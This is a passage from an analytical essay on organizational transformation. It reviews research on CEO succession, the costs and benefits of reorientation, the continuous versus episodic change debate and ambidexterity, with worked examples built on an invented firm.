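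A researcher who can measure decline can remove this illusion by comparing declining firms only with each other. In the table, 30 per cent of declining firms transform in each column. A board's intentions are much harder to measure. Suppose the boards of two equally unprofitable firms each replace the chief executive. One board thinks the strategy is sound and promotes the head of production. The other wants to leave the industry and hires someone who has done that elsewhere. The second firm transforms, and a researcher relying on the records would credit the outsider, although the board had decided on the change before hiring her.

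She may still have been necessary, because the directors might have failed to carry out their plan under the old chief executive. A causal claim about a new leader has to be about the difference between what happened and what would have happened under the old one. The sequence of events is some help in judging that difference. Haveman and colleagues describe a circular system in which poor results lead to a new chief executive, who changes what the organization does, and those changes affect results. They could not estimate all of these links together, so they analysed each outcome separately and controlled for what had happened the year before.

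Recent change in an organization's range of activities did not predict succession in either industry, which counts against the idea that boards bring in new chiefs to finish changes already under way. Succession did predict change in the following year. It was followed by a wider spread of investments among thrifts and slower expansion among hospitals. New chiefs may have moved each organization in the direction that its industry then rewarded. But the figures would be the same if a hospital's board had already wanted a narrower range of activities and chosen a chief executive to match.

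Evidence from the thrifts also confirms that boards choose successors differently in bad times. Poor performance relative to the industry made an outside succession more likely but had no reliable effect on inside successions. Comparing outsiders with insiders therefore means comparing firms that were in different condition when the new chief arrived.

*Maximizing the Impact of Outsider CEOs*, published in strategy+business, suggests that outsiders may make far more meaningful strategic changes when they join in relatively stable times than when a company hires them in upheaval. This is evidence that a new leader contributes something to change beyond the effect of a crisis, and it fits the idea that threat narrows the choices of whoever is in charge. However, a board that hires an outsider when nothing is wrong probably wants a new direction more than most boards do, so the board's intentions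 may matter even more in these cases.

### What a sudden death would reveal

The cleanest way to test whether a new leader causes transformation is to study firms whose chief executive left for reasons unrelated to the firm's results or the board's plans. Sudden deaths, such as fatal heart attacks, come close to meeting this condition. A researcher could match each firm whose chief executive died suddenly with a similar firm whose chief executive was about the same age and survived, then compare how many in each group transformed over the next few years. If succession itself causes transformation, the firms that lost their chief executive should transform more often. Economists have used sudden deaths to estimate what chief executives are worth to shareholders, but that is a different question from whether their successors change the organization's course.

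Sudden deaths of chief executives are rare. If one in 500 died suddenly each year, 1,000 firms followed for 20 years would have about 40 cases. If 9 per cent of firms normally transformed in the years that follow, a researcher would expect three or four transformations among the 40, or about eleven if succession tripled the rate. A threefold effect would probably show up in a sample of that size, but a rise from 9 to 13 per cent would add only one or two transformations, a difference that chance could easily produce or hide.

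A death makes the vacancy accidental, but the board still chooses the successor. Directors who were privately dissatisfied may bring in a reformer, while satisfied directors may promote a deputy. The comparison therefore measures the effect of having to appoint someone, averaged over all the people boards choose, and can't isolate the effect of an outsider.

Retirements at a fixed age are more common and can serve as a weaker test, because their dates do not depend on results. Harrow's founder retired in year 9, and the chief designer kept her policies. Many uneventful successions like that one would suggest that transformation depends on why the leader changed.

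### Triggers that work through one another

Tushman and Romanelli's three triggers may be stages of one process. For example, new rules may cut a hospital's margins, and the board may respond to the poor results by hiring a new chief executive, who reorganizes the hospital. In that case, an analysis that treats these events as rival causes will attribute most of the effect to the one closest to the outcome. If poor performance leads to transformation only by prompting boards to replace the chief executive, it will appear to have no effect once the analysis controls for succession, even though few of the successions would have happened without it.

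This may partly explain why performance predicted transformation so poorly in the minicomputer study. It can't explain the negative result for the banks, where rigidity under threat or early exits remain likelier explanations. The evidence that poor performance triggers transformation directly is weak, but there is better evidence for an indirect effect through boards. Among Californian hospitals, the chief executive's risk of replacement in a given year rose by about 6 per cent for each point by which return on sales fell below the industry average.

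The evidence for a causal role is strongest for a changed environment, because organizations had little control over when the shock came and because hospitals, thrifts and newspapers all changed after one. Environmental shocks explain when change becomes likely in an industry better than they explain which organizations transform, as the three hospitals in the 1975 strike illustrate. New leaders are most closely associated with the transformation of individual firms, and there is good reason to expect them to see and do things their predecessors would not. It is still unknown how much of that association arises because boards choose leaders to carry out a change they already want.

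## Does a transformation help or harm the organization?

A board that appoints a new chief executive to transform a company expects it to benefit, but a reorientation also destroys routines that took years to build. Researchers have variously found that change helps, harms or makes no difference, partly because their measures combine two separate effects.

### The cost of changing and the value of the new course

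The *process effect* is the effect of moving from the old course to the new one. Haveman and colleagues expect it to be negative, since an organization has to move resources from its normal work into reorganizing, learn new routines, and build relations with new suppliers and customers. The *content effect* is the effect of the new course itself, which may be positive or negative depending on the "luck and skill" of the people who choose it and carry it out.

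Hannan and Freeman's argument about inertia led to the prediction that organizations that change should grow more slowly and fail sooner than those that don't. Beck, Brüderl and Woywode (2002) explain the reasoning in *The Causes and Consequences of Organizational Change*. If the world is so uncertain that attempts to adapt are essentially random in their future value, good and bad changes cancel out on average, and only the harm done by the process of changing remains.

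Harrow Instruments shows how the two effects combine. Suppose it earns 10 a year from its old course, laboratory balances. Its new course, automated weighing stations, would earn 12 if everything already worked, but the process of changing costs 6 in the first year and half as much in each later year.

| Year after the change | Cost of changing | Profit on the new course | Profit on the old course if orders hold up | Profit on the old course if orders collapse |
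|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 10 | 6 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 10 | 6 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 10.5 | 10 | 6 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 11.3 | 10 | 6 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 11.6 | 10 | 6 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 11.8 | 10 | 6 |

If university orders hold up, the change costs Harrow money for two years, raises its annual earnings from the third, and makes up for the early losses only in the sixth. A researcher measuring performance after two years would conclude that the change hurt Harrow, while one measuring it in the fifth year would conclude that it helped. A finding of no effect, like Wischnevsky and Damanpour's for banks, may mean that transformation hardly matters or that its harms and benefits cancelled out over the period studied.

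If university orders collapse, the same change never leaves Harrow worse off than staying put. Its new course is no more profitable than before, but its old one is much less profitable. Haveman and colleagues argue more generally that organizations suffer if they don't adjust to a sudden shock, so the content effect of changing is more likely to be positive.

### Does change make an organization more likely to fail?

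The best-known evidence on failure comes from *Resetting the Clock* (Amburgey, Kelly and Barnett, 1993), which analysed 1,011 Finnish newspaper organizations over 193 years. It estimated the hazard of failure, which is the chance that a surviving organization will fail in the next short interval. A change raised this hazard immediately, and the extra risk then declined over time.

The "clock" in the title refers to the time an organization has had to become reliable. New organizations are especially likely to fail because their members are still learning the work and outsiders have little reason to trust them. In Hannan and Freeman's theory, a fundamental change puts an established organization partly back in this vulnerable position.

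This example uses invented figures to illustrate a temporary rise in the hazard of closing. Suppose a newspaper normally has a 4 per cent chance of closing each year, and a change adds 4 percentage points in the first year, 2 in the second, 1 in the third, and so on. After five years, about 25 of every 100 newspapers that changed would have closed, compared with 18 of every 100 that did not. Most of the additional closures would come in the first two years.

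Amburgey and colleagues also found that the effects of a change depended on when in its life an organization made it. A change made further changes of the same type more likely, and this effect, too, was strongest at first. Newspapers were therefore most likely to change again when they were most fragile. Sastry's simulated organizations behaved similarly, and she proposed a trial period for them after each reorientation.

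These results concern particular types of change, and a newspaper that alters one feature has not undergone a transformation. Changing several features together could well do more harm than changing one, but it could do less harm than changing them one by one if Miller was right that mismatched parts are harmful.

Beck and colleagues dispute the claim that change leads to more change. They suspect that some organizations are more prone to change than others, so those that changed often in the past will also change often in the future, even if no change causes another. In their data on Viennese newspapers from 1918 to 1938, a standard analysis suggested that past changes in the number of issues per week made further changes more likely (a coefficient of 0.457). When they compared each newspaper only with itself, the coefficient became −1.077, which suggests that each change made another less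 likely.

The method probably exaggerates the reversal, however. If a newspaper changes exactly once, it has no changes in any later month, so in its record a change will always appear to make another less likely. The 38 newspapers that changed did so 61 times in all, so at least 15 of them changed exactly once. The data therefore don't show whether one change really makes another more likely.

Research on savings and loan associations produced more favourable results. Beck and colleagues list Haveman's *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (1992) among the studies in which change did not raise the death rate. Haveman examined these associations while deregulation was transforming their industry. She concluded that change could improve performance and survival if it responded to a dramatic restructuring of the environment and built on the organization's existing abilities. An association that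 moved from home loans to loans on shops and offices, for example, could still use its skill in valuing property.

The results for newspapers and thrifts are compatible if changing did similar harm in both industries but brought different benefits. The Finnish newspaper data average across two centuries of quiet and troubled times. The thrifts changed when their old business was under unusual pressure, so staying the same was a worse option for them than for a typical newspaper.

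### Minicomputers and cement

*Executive Succession and Organization Outcomes in Turbulent Environments* (Virany, Tushman and Romanelli, 1992) examines performance rather than survival, and whether it matters who leads the change. It covers minicomputer firms founded between 1968 and 1971. Replacing the chief executive and changing the wider executive team each independently improved later performance. Succession helped more when it coincided with a reorientation.

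Virany and colleagues explain this as learning. First-order learning makes an organization better at what it already does, while second-order learning leads it to question its assumptions. New executives bring knowledge and ways of talking to one another that the old team lacked, so the team becomes better at recognizing and responding to changed conditions.

They also looked at longer patterns and found two ways in which firms adapted:

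- Most often, a firm replaced its chief executive, made sweeping changes to the executive team and reoriented.
- More rarely, a firm reoriented and changed the executive team but kept its chief executive. Over the long term, these firms performed better.

In their view, consistently successful firms learned a great deal by bringing in new executives and adopting new strategies, while keeping the same chief executive maintained continuity with what they already did well.

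The long-term pattern seems to conflict with the finding that replacing the chief executive helps. Both can be true if a new chief helps firms whose old one has become unsuitable, while the most successful firms have chiefs who can manage several reorientations. But boards tend to keep chief executives whose results are good. If a firm prospers for another reason, such as a good product, its chief will probably still be in the job after two reorientations, and a researcher may credit the prosperity to keeping the same chief. The pattern is therefore weak evidence that a board should keep its chief executive through a transformation.

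Tushman later studied a much slower-moving industry with Lori Rosenkopf. *Executive Succession, Strategic Reorientation and Performance Growth* (1996) covers American cement producers from 1918 to 1986. Reorientations were associated with worse later performance in stable conditions, but the association was significantly more positive in turbulent ones.

The result supports the idea that an organization's surroundings affect whether change helps, but it doesn't establish that cement producers gained on balance by reorienting in turbulent times. If reorientation lowered a producer's growth by 3 points in stable conditions, for example, the relationship between reorientation and growth would be more positive in turbulent conditions whether reorientation raised growth by 2 points there or lowered it by 1.

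Replacing the chief executive showed the opposite pattern. Replacement alone was associated with better later performance in stable conditions, but the relationship was significantly more negative in turbulent ones. Tushman and Rosenkopf had argued that a new chief who inherits the old team tends to bring about incremental change, whereas a reorientation, or a new chief together with a new team, brings about discontinuous change. A chief who only refines the existing course can help a producer if that course still suits its market, but may make things worse if it doesn't.

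This argument only partly reconciles the cement results with those for minicomputers. In the turbulent minicomputer industry, chief executive succession improved performance independently of changes to the executive team, while among cement producers succession by itself did less well in turbulence. The industries differ in many ways besides their pace, and the two studies share an author and a theoretical approach, so it would help if unconnected researchers repeated the comparison.

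### Who changes, and who disappears from the data

Comparing organizations that changed with those that didn't can give the wrong answer about whether change helps or harms. Suppose a strong firm earns a profit of 10 a year for five years, then changes and earns 8 a year for the next five. A weak firm never changes and earns 4 a year for all ten years. Profit averages 6 in the years before or without a change and 8 in the years after one, so change appears to add 2 a year. But it reduced the strong firm's profit by 2 a year, and no other firm changed.

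The error can also go the other way. If the weak firm had changed, raising its profit from 4 to 5, while the strong firm stayed at 10, the average would have been 8 without a change and 5 after one. Change would seem to cost 3 a year when it actually added 1. Boards often replace their leaders because results are bad, so this second case may be common among firms with new chief executives.

Beck and colleagues measured how much this matters in a study of new businesses in Munich and Upper Bavaria. They used interviews with founders who had registered a business in 1985 or 1986 and related annual growth in employment to five kinds of change. To separate the effect of a change from a firm's underlying strength, they gave each firm its own baseline:

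*g*ᵢₜ = *β*·*x*ᵢₜ + *γ*·ageᵢₜ + *α*ᵢ + *ε*ᵢₜ

Here *g* is the growth of firm *i* in year *t*, *x* is 0 before the change and 1 after it, *α* is the firm's constant baseline, and *ε* is chance variation. *β* measures how each firm's growth after a change differed from its own growth before. A value of 0.10 means growth was roughly ten percentage points a year higher after the change.

| Change | Estimate without firm baselines | Estimate with firm baselines |
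|---|---|---|
| More space | 0.102 | −0.019 |
| More equity | 0.083 | −0.010 |
| New legal form | 0.056 | 0.000 |
| New location | 0.051 | −0.024 |
| New chief executive | −0.002 | −0.107 |

With baselines, none of the first four changes had a reliable effect on growth. They appeared to raise it without baselines because growing firms need more space and capital. Replacing the chief executive had the only reliable effect of the five. It was associated with growth about ten points lower with baselines, though it seemed harmless without them.

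This result supports Hannan and Freeman's view that changes to an organization's core are more dangerous than changes at its edges, but it provides little evidence about large companies. The businesses had 2.2 workers on average in their first year, and 96 per cent began with fewer than ten. Replacing the chief of a firm that small may mean losing the founder and much of the firm's know-how. The baselines also can't correct for trends. If a firm was already declining when it replaced its chief, some of the later loss is due to that earlier decline.

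Firms that close during a transformation distort measures of performance as well as counts of transformations. Suppose ten firms, each with a profit of 10, reorient. Four close within a year, and the other six raise their profit to 13. A researcher who looks only at the survivors will report a gain of 3, but if the closed firms are counted as earning nothing, the average for all ten falls to 7.8. Beck and colleagues' method needs at least three yearly employment figures per firm, which reduced their sample from 1,703 firms to 1,380. Their estimates would leave out a firm that replaced its chief executive in its second year and closed the same year, so they may understate the harm.

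Studies of failure avoid this problem because they include organizations that closed. But they can't estimate a separate baseline risk for each organization, because each one closes only once. In an ordinary analysis of the Munich data, all five kinds of change appeared to reduce the risk of closure, but Beck and colleagues think this result is probably biased.

The same doubt applies to the Finnish newspapers, but in the opposite direction. If struggling newspapers were more likely to change, some of the extra closures after a change were due to existing weakness. The later fall in risk doesn't settle the matter, because it would occur even if no newspaper recovered. Suppose that 100 newspapers change, of which 50 are weak, with a 20 per cent risk of closing each year, and 50 are strong, with a 2 per cent risk. The group's risk is 11 per cent in the first year and about 7 per cent in the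 sixth, because most of the weak newspapers have closed by then. To show that change itself raised the risk of closing, a researcher would need to know how each newspaper was doing beforehand.

Luck can distort comparisons too. If Harrow usually earns 10 but has a bad year and earns 6, the board may order a change. The next year's profit will probably be nearer 10 whatever the board does, so the change will seem to have worked. Statisticians call this regression toward the mean. In *The effect of core change on performance*, Greve (1999) tested this effect against inertia using American radio stations that switched programme formats between 1984 and 1992. He found that the switches made performance decline, as inertia theory predicts. According to Beck and colleagues, Greve estimated how likely each organization was to change and included that estimate in his analysis of performance. They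 note that this method works only if researchers know enough about the organizations to predict which will change.

### When is a transformation worth its cost?

The evidence supports a rough condition for when to transform. A transformation pays if

*G* × *H* > *C* + *q* × *V*

where *G* is the yearly gain from the new course over the old one, *H* is the number of years before the environment changes again, *C* is the total cost of changing, *q* is the added chance of failure, and *V* is what the organization would be worth if it survived. For Harrow, *C* is 12. If *q* is 0.05 and *V* is 100, the right-hand side is 17. With orders holding up, *G* is 2, so the new course has to last eight and a half years to justify the change. If orders collapse, *G* is 6 and just under three years is enough.

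Turbulence therefore has opposite effects on the decision. It increases *G* because the old course loses value, which fits the results for cement producers and thrifts. It also shortens *H* if another upheaval soon makes the new course obsolete. Virany and colleagues' results for minicomputer makers fit both effects. Firms that transformed abruptly in response to basic changes in their environment performed better over their lives than those that never transformed or those that transformed excessively without such a stimulus.

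Whether a transformation helps also depends on the firm's cash. Changing costs money before it brings gains, so a firm with no reserves may fail in the first year of a transformation that would have paid for itself by the third. This is a reason to begin soon after a lasting shift in the environment, while the firm can still afford a bad year. Haveman and colleagues found that when Californian hospitals and thrifts responded to new rules, especially by changing their chief executive, the effect on performance depended on the timing.

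Acting early also increases the risk of reorganizing in response to a temporary dip, the situation where the evidence for transformation is weakest. A board can reduce that risk by looking for lasting causes, such as a new law or customers who have bought a different kind of machine.

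## Can an organization change deeply without a crisis or a sudden break?

Most of the evidence so far comes from company histories, which record large and formal changes. But researchers who spent time inside organizations often saw people keep altering their work in small ways, and sometimes the organization ended up very different. These findings bear on two claims in Tushman and Romanelli's theory: that deep change needs a push, such as a crisis or a new leader, and that it happens all at once. The claims are separate, because an organization might reorient abruptly in a calm year or change gradually over a decade of trouble.

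Weick and Quinn's 1999 review supplied the usual terms for the dispute. *Episodic change* is infrequent and usually planned, with leaders replacing an old strategy or structure after the organization has built up inertia. *Continuous change* is a stream of small adjustments that people make as they improvise and learn, which may or may not add up to something larger. In an inert organization, leaders have to unfreeze the old arrangement, change it, and freeze the new one in place. Where change is continuous, Weick and Quinn reversed the order. Leaders briefly freeze what people are doing so everyone can see the pattern, then rebalance it and let it move again.

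### Six computer businesses

Brown and Eisenhardt made the best-known case for continuous change. Between 1993 and 1995, as the internet and multimedia were unsettling the computer industry, they conducted 81 interviews in nine business units at nine companies. They set aside the three middling units and compared the other six, which happened to form three pairs with similar strategies.

| Strategy | Unit with the better projects | Unit with the worse projects |
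|---|---|---|
| Pioneering new technology | Midas: 20% of projects had problems; it kept its lead in its market | NewWave: 100% had problems; it later lost money |
| Combining other firms' components | Cruising: 15% had problems; it rose from also-ran to market leader | Wanderer: 100% had problems; its profits fell by 6% |
| Moving from mainframes to networks of smaller computers | Titan: none had problems; it grew from a regional firm into a worldwide leader | Saturn: 100% had problems; its revenue and profits were flat |

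A project had a problem if, for example, it ran late, competed with another project in the same unit, or stopped and started again.

Managers at the better units set a few firm rules and left the rest open. At Cruising, marketing managers were responsible for each product's definition and profits, and engineering managers for its schedule. Senior managers ranked all the projects by the size of their likely markets and drew a line across the list. Anyone who wanted to add a project from below the line had to drop one from above it. Developers could still redesign a product until the last moment, and people from different projects met every week and borrowed one another's ideas.

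Saturn and Wanderer had many more rules. Each project went through a fixed series of steps, and specialists checked their own part against a specification, but nobody was responsible for the definition or profits of the whole product. Saturn released one product and sold about a tenth of what it had expected. NewWave had very few rules. A vice-president might walk down the hall and tell developers to add a feature, and every project there was late.

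The better units also spent small sums on many guesses about the future. Midas assigned five to ten developers to an experimental product, compared with 40 on its main one. Titan asked an accounting firm about the effects of a proposed change in European tax law so it could adapt its software early. By contrast, NewWave and Saturn each spent months on a single strategic plan, and NewWave's relied on an assumption about technology that turned out to be wrong. At Wanderer, managers reacted to whatever vision a senior executive had announced most recently.

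Finally, the better units had a routine for moving people from one project to the next. Midas released a new version of its main product every 24 months. Its technical experts spent six months working out the concept for the next version while the other developers did small projects, and then the other developers joined them. Saturn had no such routine, and two of its projects had been running for 15 years.

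Brown and Eisenhardt concluded that the change they observed was more than incremental but less than radical, and did not fit the idea of a deep structure that stays the same for years. They limited the claim to competitive, fast-moving industries. Wanderer's lock-step process, for instance, worked well in its sister units, whose markets changed more slowly.

Six cases are too few to test a theory, though they can suggest one. The people who rated the projects also described how they managed them, and managers whose projects are going well may remember their priorities as clearer than they were. Brown and Eisenhardt also looked at how the units fared later, partly using outside sources, which reduces this worry a little. The three middling units help too, because they managed current projects much as the best units did but made only weak attempts to probe the future and had no routine for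 transitions.

### Did these businesses change deeply?

A defender of Tushman and Romanelli can accept all these findings and still argue that a stream of new products is normal in a convergent period. Midas had dominated its market for a decade before the study and still dominated it afterwards. Every two years it sold a faster version of its software to customers who wanted the fastest available. By Tushman and Romanelli's 1985 definitions, five such releases in ten years refine one strategic orientation, however ingenious each is.

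Titan is harder to dismiss, because it moved to a new technology, expanded from one region to the world, and tried out a stripped-down product for shops that sold personal computers. But Brown and Eisenhardt were studying product development. They did not trace whether power had passed to a different group or whether managers had begun to reward different work, so it is unclear whether Titan transformed or only grew.

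The way Cruising worked changed more than its products did. Its managers first got rid of a bureaucratic development process and made particular people responsible for whole projects. Engineers who had once taken pride in not using anyone else's ideas began to borrow freely. The managers then worked on their view of the future, and last on the rhythm of releases. This took several years, and each step relied on the one before. Saturn's managers tried to start with a grand strategy but never carried it out, because problems with current products kept getting in the way.

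Cruising therefore fits the gradualist account of the pace of change, but it supports Tushman and Romanelli on what triggers it. Its market share and profits had fallen for two years before the study, and it was in the middle of a turnaround.

The clearest example of gradual transformation in the article is Hewlett-Packard, which Brown and Eisenhardt mention only in passing. They write that it turned from an instruments company into a computer firm through continuous product innovation, without an abrupt break. That is close to the slow version of Harrow Instruments' story. They don't say when Hewlett-Packard's structure, controls and distribution of power changed, so a reader can't tell whether these also changed gradually or at some point changed abruptly.

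The defender's reply also has a weakness, because every organization keeps something the same and a defender can always call that the deep structure. If Midas had changed its customers, a defender could have pointed to its commitment to speed, and if it had given that up, to the two-year release cycle. No evidence could contradict a theory defended this way. To test the theory, researchers have to name the basic choices in advance, as Tushman and Romanelli did with their five domains, and then accept the result even if some other feature of the organization has stayed the same.

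### A support department and a church

Orlikowski's *Improvising Organizational Transformation Over Time* (1996) examines changes in daily work over two years in the customer support department of a large American software company, which she calls Zeta. The department had adopted Lotus Notes, a program for sharing documents and databases, and used it to log customers' calls. As staff fitted the program into their work, they experimented and adjusted their routines, and these small changes led to others. Her companion paper, *Evolving with Notes* (1995), reports that the department eventually changed who did which work, how people collaborated, how knowledge spread, and how the department coordinated with units inside and outside the company.

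Orlikowski concluded that people can transform an organization through ordinary practice, and that researchers who watch practice closely don't have to assume change is discontinuous. In *An improvisational model for change management*, Orlikowski and Hofman used the same case to distinguish three types of change. Anticipated changes happen as managers intended, emergent changes arise from use without anyone planning them, and opportunity-based changes are deliberate responses to something unplanned that came up.

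The types can build on one another. Suppose Harrow's managers replace the engineers' paper notes with a shared log of customer complaints, and the engineers use it as planned. Sales staff then start to read the log before they visit customers, which nobody had foreseen. A manager notices that the sales staff now know more about faults than the engineers do, and lets them decide which faults the workshop should fix first. The new log has moved a little power from engineers to sales staff, although nobody intended it to.

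The Zeta study shows how one department reorganized its work without an upheaval, but it provides much less evidence about whole organizations. Zeta remained a software company that supported its customers, and a department can change how it handles calls while the firm's strategy and ruling group stay the same.

*Radical Change Accidentally* (Plowman, Baker and colleagues, 2007) describes a church that changed much more. Mission Church, another invented name, stood in the centre of a large city in the American southwest. It had once been the church of the city's wealthiest people, but had been in decline for more than 50 years. Its greeters had instructions to keep homeless people away from the front doors. In 1999, some young people who were bored with Sunday school suggested over dinner that they could serve hot breakfasts to the homeless instead. Five weeks later, 19 volunteers served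 the first breakfast to 75 people, and attendance soon passed 200.

About six months later, a doctor who was helping with the breakfasts brought a stethoscope and medicine samples and began to see patients. Other doctors joined him, and dental and eye clinics followed. In 2000 the church rewrote its mission statement to emphasize people on the margins of society. By 2004 it had a separate nonprofit organization, contracts with the city, and a day centre that served thousands of homeless people. Some of them sang in the choir and served as ushers, and many of the church's wealthy members had left.

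Plowman and colleagues identified three kinds of action that turned the breakfasts into a larger change. People found new resources, such as the doctor's skills and grants from the city. The pastors and staff adopted a new vocabulary, speaking of a ministry *with* the homeless, not *to* them. The third kind was symbolic. The church took down a plaque honouring a former Ku Klux Klan leader, had it melted into a communion chalice, and gave the chalice to a mainly Black congregation. Complaints kept the process from running out of control. When neighbouring businesses objected to the morning queue, for example, staff opened the day centre before office workers arrived.

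At least four of Tushman and Romanelli's five domains changed. The church had new beliefs about whom it was for, offered new services, gained a new organization with its own board, and lost many of the members who had opposed the change. Plowman and colleagues say less about its control systems. They argue that the case directly contradicts the claim that small changes don't accumulate into fundamental ones, and they stress that nobody had intended the result.

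The church is weaker evidence that deep change needs no trigger. Plowman and colleagues argue that the breakfasts could grow into something radical only because the church was already unstable. Decades of decline had weakened it, its members were in conflict over its identity, and it had new pastors, a married couple who unlocked the doors and welcomed gay members. Poor performance and new leaders are two of Tushman and Romanelli's three triggers. Plowman and colleagues reply that the pastors had been there for four years and had tried many other remedies before anyone thought of the breakfasts. That rules out the pastors arriving with a plan and carrying it out, but it doesn't rule out a delayed effect like the one Haveman and colleagues found among Californian thrifts, where new rules led to more changes of chief executive only after several years.

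The pace of the change is also open to dispute. Four years between the first breakfast and the founding of the nonprofit organization is slow for a corporate reorganization but quick after 50 years of decline, so whether the change counts as rapid again depends on the time limit chosen. A historian who had only the church's annual records might well report a reorientation between 1999 and 2003, under new leaders and after a long period of poor results.

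The study is also limited because it is a single case told in retrospect. The researchers became involved about five years after the first breakfast, when the people they interviewed already knew the outcome. They checked the accounts against newspaper articles and church documents, which helps correct false dates, but people may still have traced too much of the change back to one dinner. The researchers wrote about this church because it had changed so much. Many churches serve breakfasts without changing, and one case can't show how often such a small beginning leads to a transformation.

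Even so, it suggests that changes made by front-line staff and volunteers matter most when an organization is already unsettled. In a confident and prosperous congregation, the breakfast would probably not have grown into anything larger, or someone would have stopped it. Girod and Whittington found a similar pattern in large corporations, where companies that were in decline or had replaced their top managers were more sensitive to small changes. If this is right, improvisation from below may be one of the ways an upheaval happens rather than an alternative to it. The pastors at Mission Church acted much as Weick and Quinn recommended for continuous change. They noticed a pattern in what other people were doing and gave it a name that attracted more people.

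### Changing by the calendar

Midas's developers knew when each new project would start, so the company didn't need decline or conflict to prompt it. Making changes at times set in advance is called *time pacing*. Most theories of organizational change, including Tushman and Romanelli's, assume event pacing, in which people change course in response to events, often failures.

Gersick's 1988 study of project groups is the best-known evidence that the passage of time alone can prompt deep change. The groups changed their approach about halfway through their allotted time, apparently because members noticed how much time they had used and how much was left.

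In 1994 she described something similar on a larger scale, in a new company. Its chief executive set a series of milestones, and at each one he checked the company's progress, reconsidered where it was heading, and adjusted the path. Brown and Eisenhardt, who discuss both studies, argue that such scheduled reviews keep organizations from sticking too long to a course that no longer makes sense.

Time pacing can also help with Gersick's cognitive barrier, because a scheduled review takes place whether or not anyone has noticed trouble. If Harrow's university orders shrink by 2 per cent a year and its board reconsiders the strategy only when orders have fallen by 15 per cent, the board will wait about eight years. If the board instead reviews the strategy every two years, it will have done so four times by then, and at the first review Harrow will still have nearly all of its customers and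 cash.

A fixed rhythm also limits how often an organization changes. Midas once broke its 24-month cycle to release an extra product to counter a competitor. The extra work delayed the main product, developers and sales staff became confused about how the products differed, and sales of the main product suffered. Sastry proposed her trial period to prevent this kind of harm.

Schedules are a limited source of deep change. Every two years, people at Midas decided what the next version of their software should contain, but the schedule never required them to ask whether Midas should be making that kind of software. The milestones in Gersick's new venture did prompt its chief executive to reconsider the company's direction, but a start-up has had little time to develop inertia. A review can lead to a transformation only if the participants are willing to discuss basic choices, and motivational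 barriers and obligations can still prevent that.

Gersick's groups also make it harder to count time pacing as evidence for gradual change. Each group went through a stable period, a quick change and another stable period, which is a punctuated pattern without a crisis. Her work is therefore evidence that change doesn't need a shock, but not that it can happen without a sudden break.

### Two organizations under one roof

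Michael Tushman himself came to doubt that organizations had to wait for an upheaval. In 1996 he and Charles O'Reilly proposed that they should become ambidextrous, refining their current work while exploring new directions. *Ambidexterity as a dynamic capability* (O'Reilly and Tushman, 2008) attributes the need for this to the inertia that comes with success, which the 1985 theory also describes and which the paper calls the success syndrome. Organizations caught in it reorient late or never, and many don't survive. The paper cites research which found that only 28 of the 266 largest American manufacturers of 1917 were still on the list 80 years later.

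Their proposal builds on James March's distinction between exploitation, getting better at what an organization already does, and exploration, searching for something new. An organization that only exploits becomes efficient at work that nobody wants any more, while one that only explores keeps dropping its experiments before it has learned to do any of them well. Robert Duncan suggested in 1976 that organizations could switch between the two, using a loose structure to develop an innovation and a stricter one to carry it out. O'Reilly and Tushman think this works if markets move slowly enough, but that otherwise a firm needs separate units, each with its own skills, incentives and culture, and a senior team that holds them together.

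O'Reilly and Tushman give *USA Today* as one example. The newspaper and its website operated as separate units, but their editors met every day to share news stories. O'Reilly and Tushman stress links like this because, without them, the new unit loses access to the older one's strengths, and the company has little reason to keep it rather than sell it.

Ambidexterity also provides a way around the argument that partial change fails. In the earlier payoff table, Harrow earned 10 a year from its old product and management, 14 from the new ones, and only 6 from either mixture. Instead of passing through a mixture, Harrow could set up a small unit that has both the new product and the new management, and leave the rest of the company alone. If the new unit makes up a share *s* of the firm, and running two systems side by side costs *c* a year, profit is

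10(1 − *s*) + 14*s* − *c* = 10 + 4*s* − *c*

With *c* at 1, Harrow earns 9.5 when the new unit is an eighth of the firm, 10 when it is a quarter, and 12 when it is three-quarters. Profit dips slightly at first, then rises as the firm moves people into the new unit. Product and management still change together, as Miller's argument requires, but only inside the new unit. The whole firm could then transform over ten years without a crisis or a sudden break.

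These figures generously assume that a small unit earns its share of the profit from the first day, although returns from exploration are uncertain and slow. They also leave out the conflict that O'Reilly and Tushman expect between the old business and the new one. The engineers who make balances would be funding a unit whose growth reduces their influence, and the executive committee would have to defend the unit in years when it lost money. A firm of 120 people may not have enough managers to run two systems.

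O'Reilly and Tushman collect mixed evidence. In one study of 300 small companies, those that pursued both efficiency and flexibility did worse than those that concentrated on one of them. Clayton Christensen, who studied firms that lost their markets to cheaper technologies, thought that an established company had to put such a technology in a separate organization. But research on 139 smaller firms found that ambidexterity was more successful where the top managers worked closely together. O'Reilly and Tushman also list companies that have survived in a different industry from the one they started in, such as Goodrich, which went from fire hoses to aerospace. These examples show that firms can change industries, but not whether they did so by running old and new businesses side by side or through a series of upheavals.

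The proposal revises the 1985 theory less than it may seem. O'Reilly and Tushman still hold that success breeds inertia and that a business needs an internally consistent set of choices, but they have dropped the assumption that a company can have only one such set at a time. Firms that alternate between exploring and exploiting are hard to distinguish from firms that go through convergent periods and reorientations, except that managers in the alternating firms choose when to switch.

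### Are the two sides measuring the same thing?

Weick and Quinn suggested that part of the disagreement comes from how closely observers look at an organization. From a distance, it seems to repeat itself for years and occasionally undergo a revolution, while from close up, people are adapting all the time. The main studies on the two sides do differ in what researchers observed and for how long.

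| Study | What the researchers followed | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Romanelli and Tushman | Strategy, structure and power in whole firms | Many years of each firm's history |
| Brown and Eisenhardt | Product development in business units | Visits of several days, with interviews about earlier projects |
| Orlikowski | Working practices in one department | Two years |
| Plowman and colleagues | Mission, activities and membership of one church | About ten years, mostly in retrospect |

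Two people can describe the same company accurately and disagree about whether it changes continuously, depending on how they studied it. Under the theory, reorientations happen only every decade or so, so someone who spends two years with a support department will hardly ever witness one. But 20 years of annual reports won't reveal that the support staff changed how they share their notes.

The same changes can look sudden or continuous depending on the level of observation. A company might have 26 project groups that each last a year and, like Gersick's groups, change their approach abruptly at the midpoint. If the groups start two weeks apart, one of them changes its approach every two weeks. A member of any one group sees one abrupt change a year, while the chief executive sees the company changing continuously. Midas similarly combined sudden and steady change, with a large reassignment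 of developers every two years and a steady stream of products for its customers.

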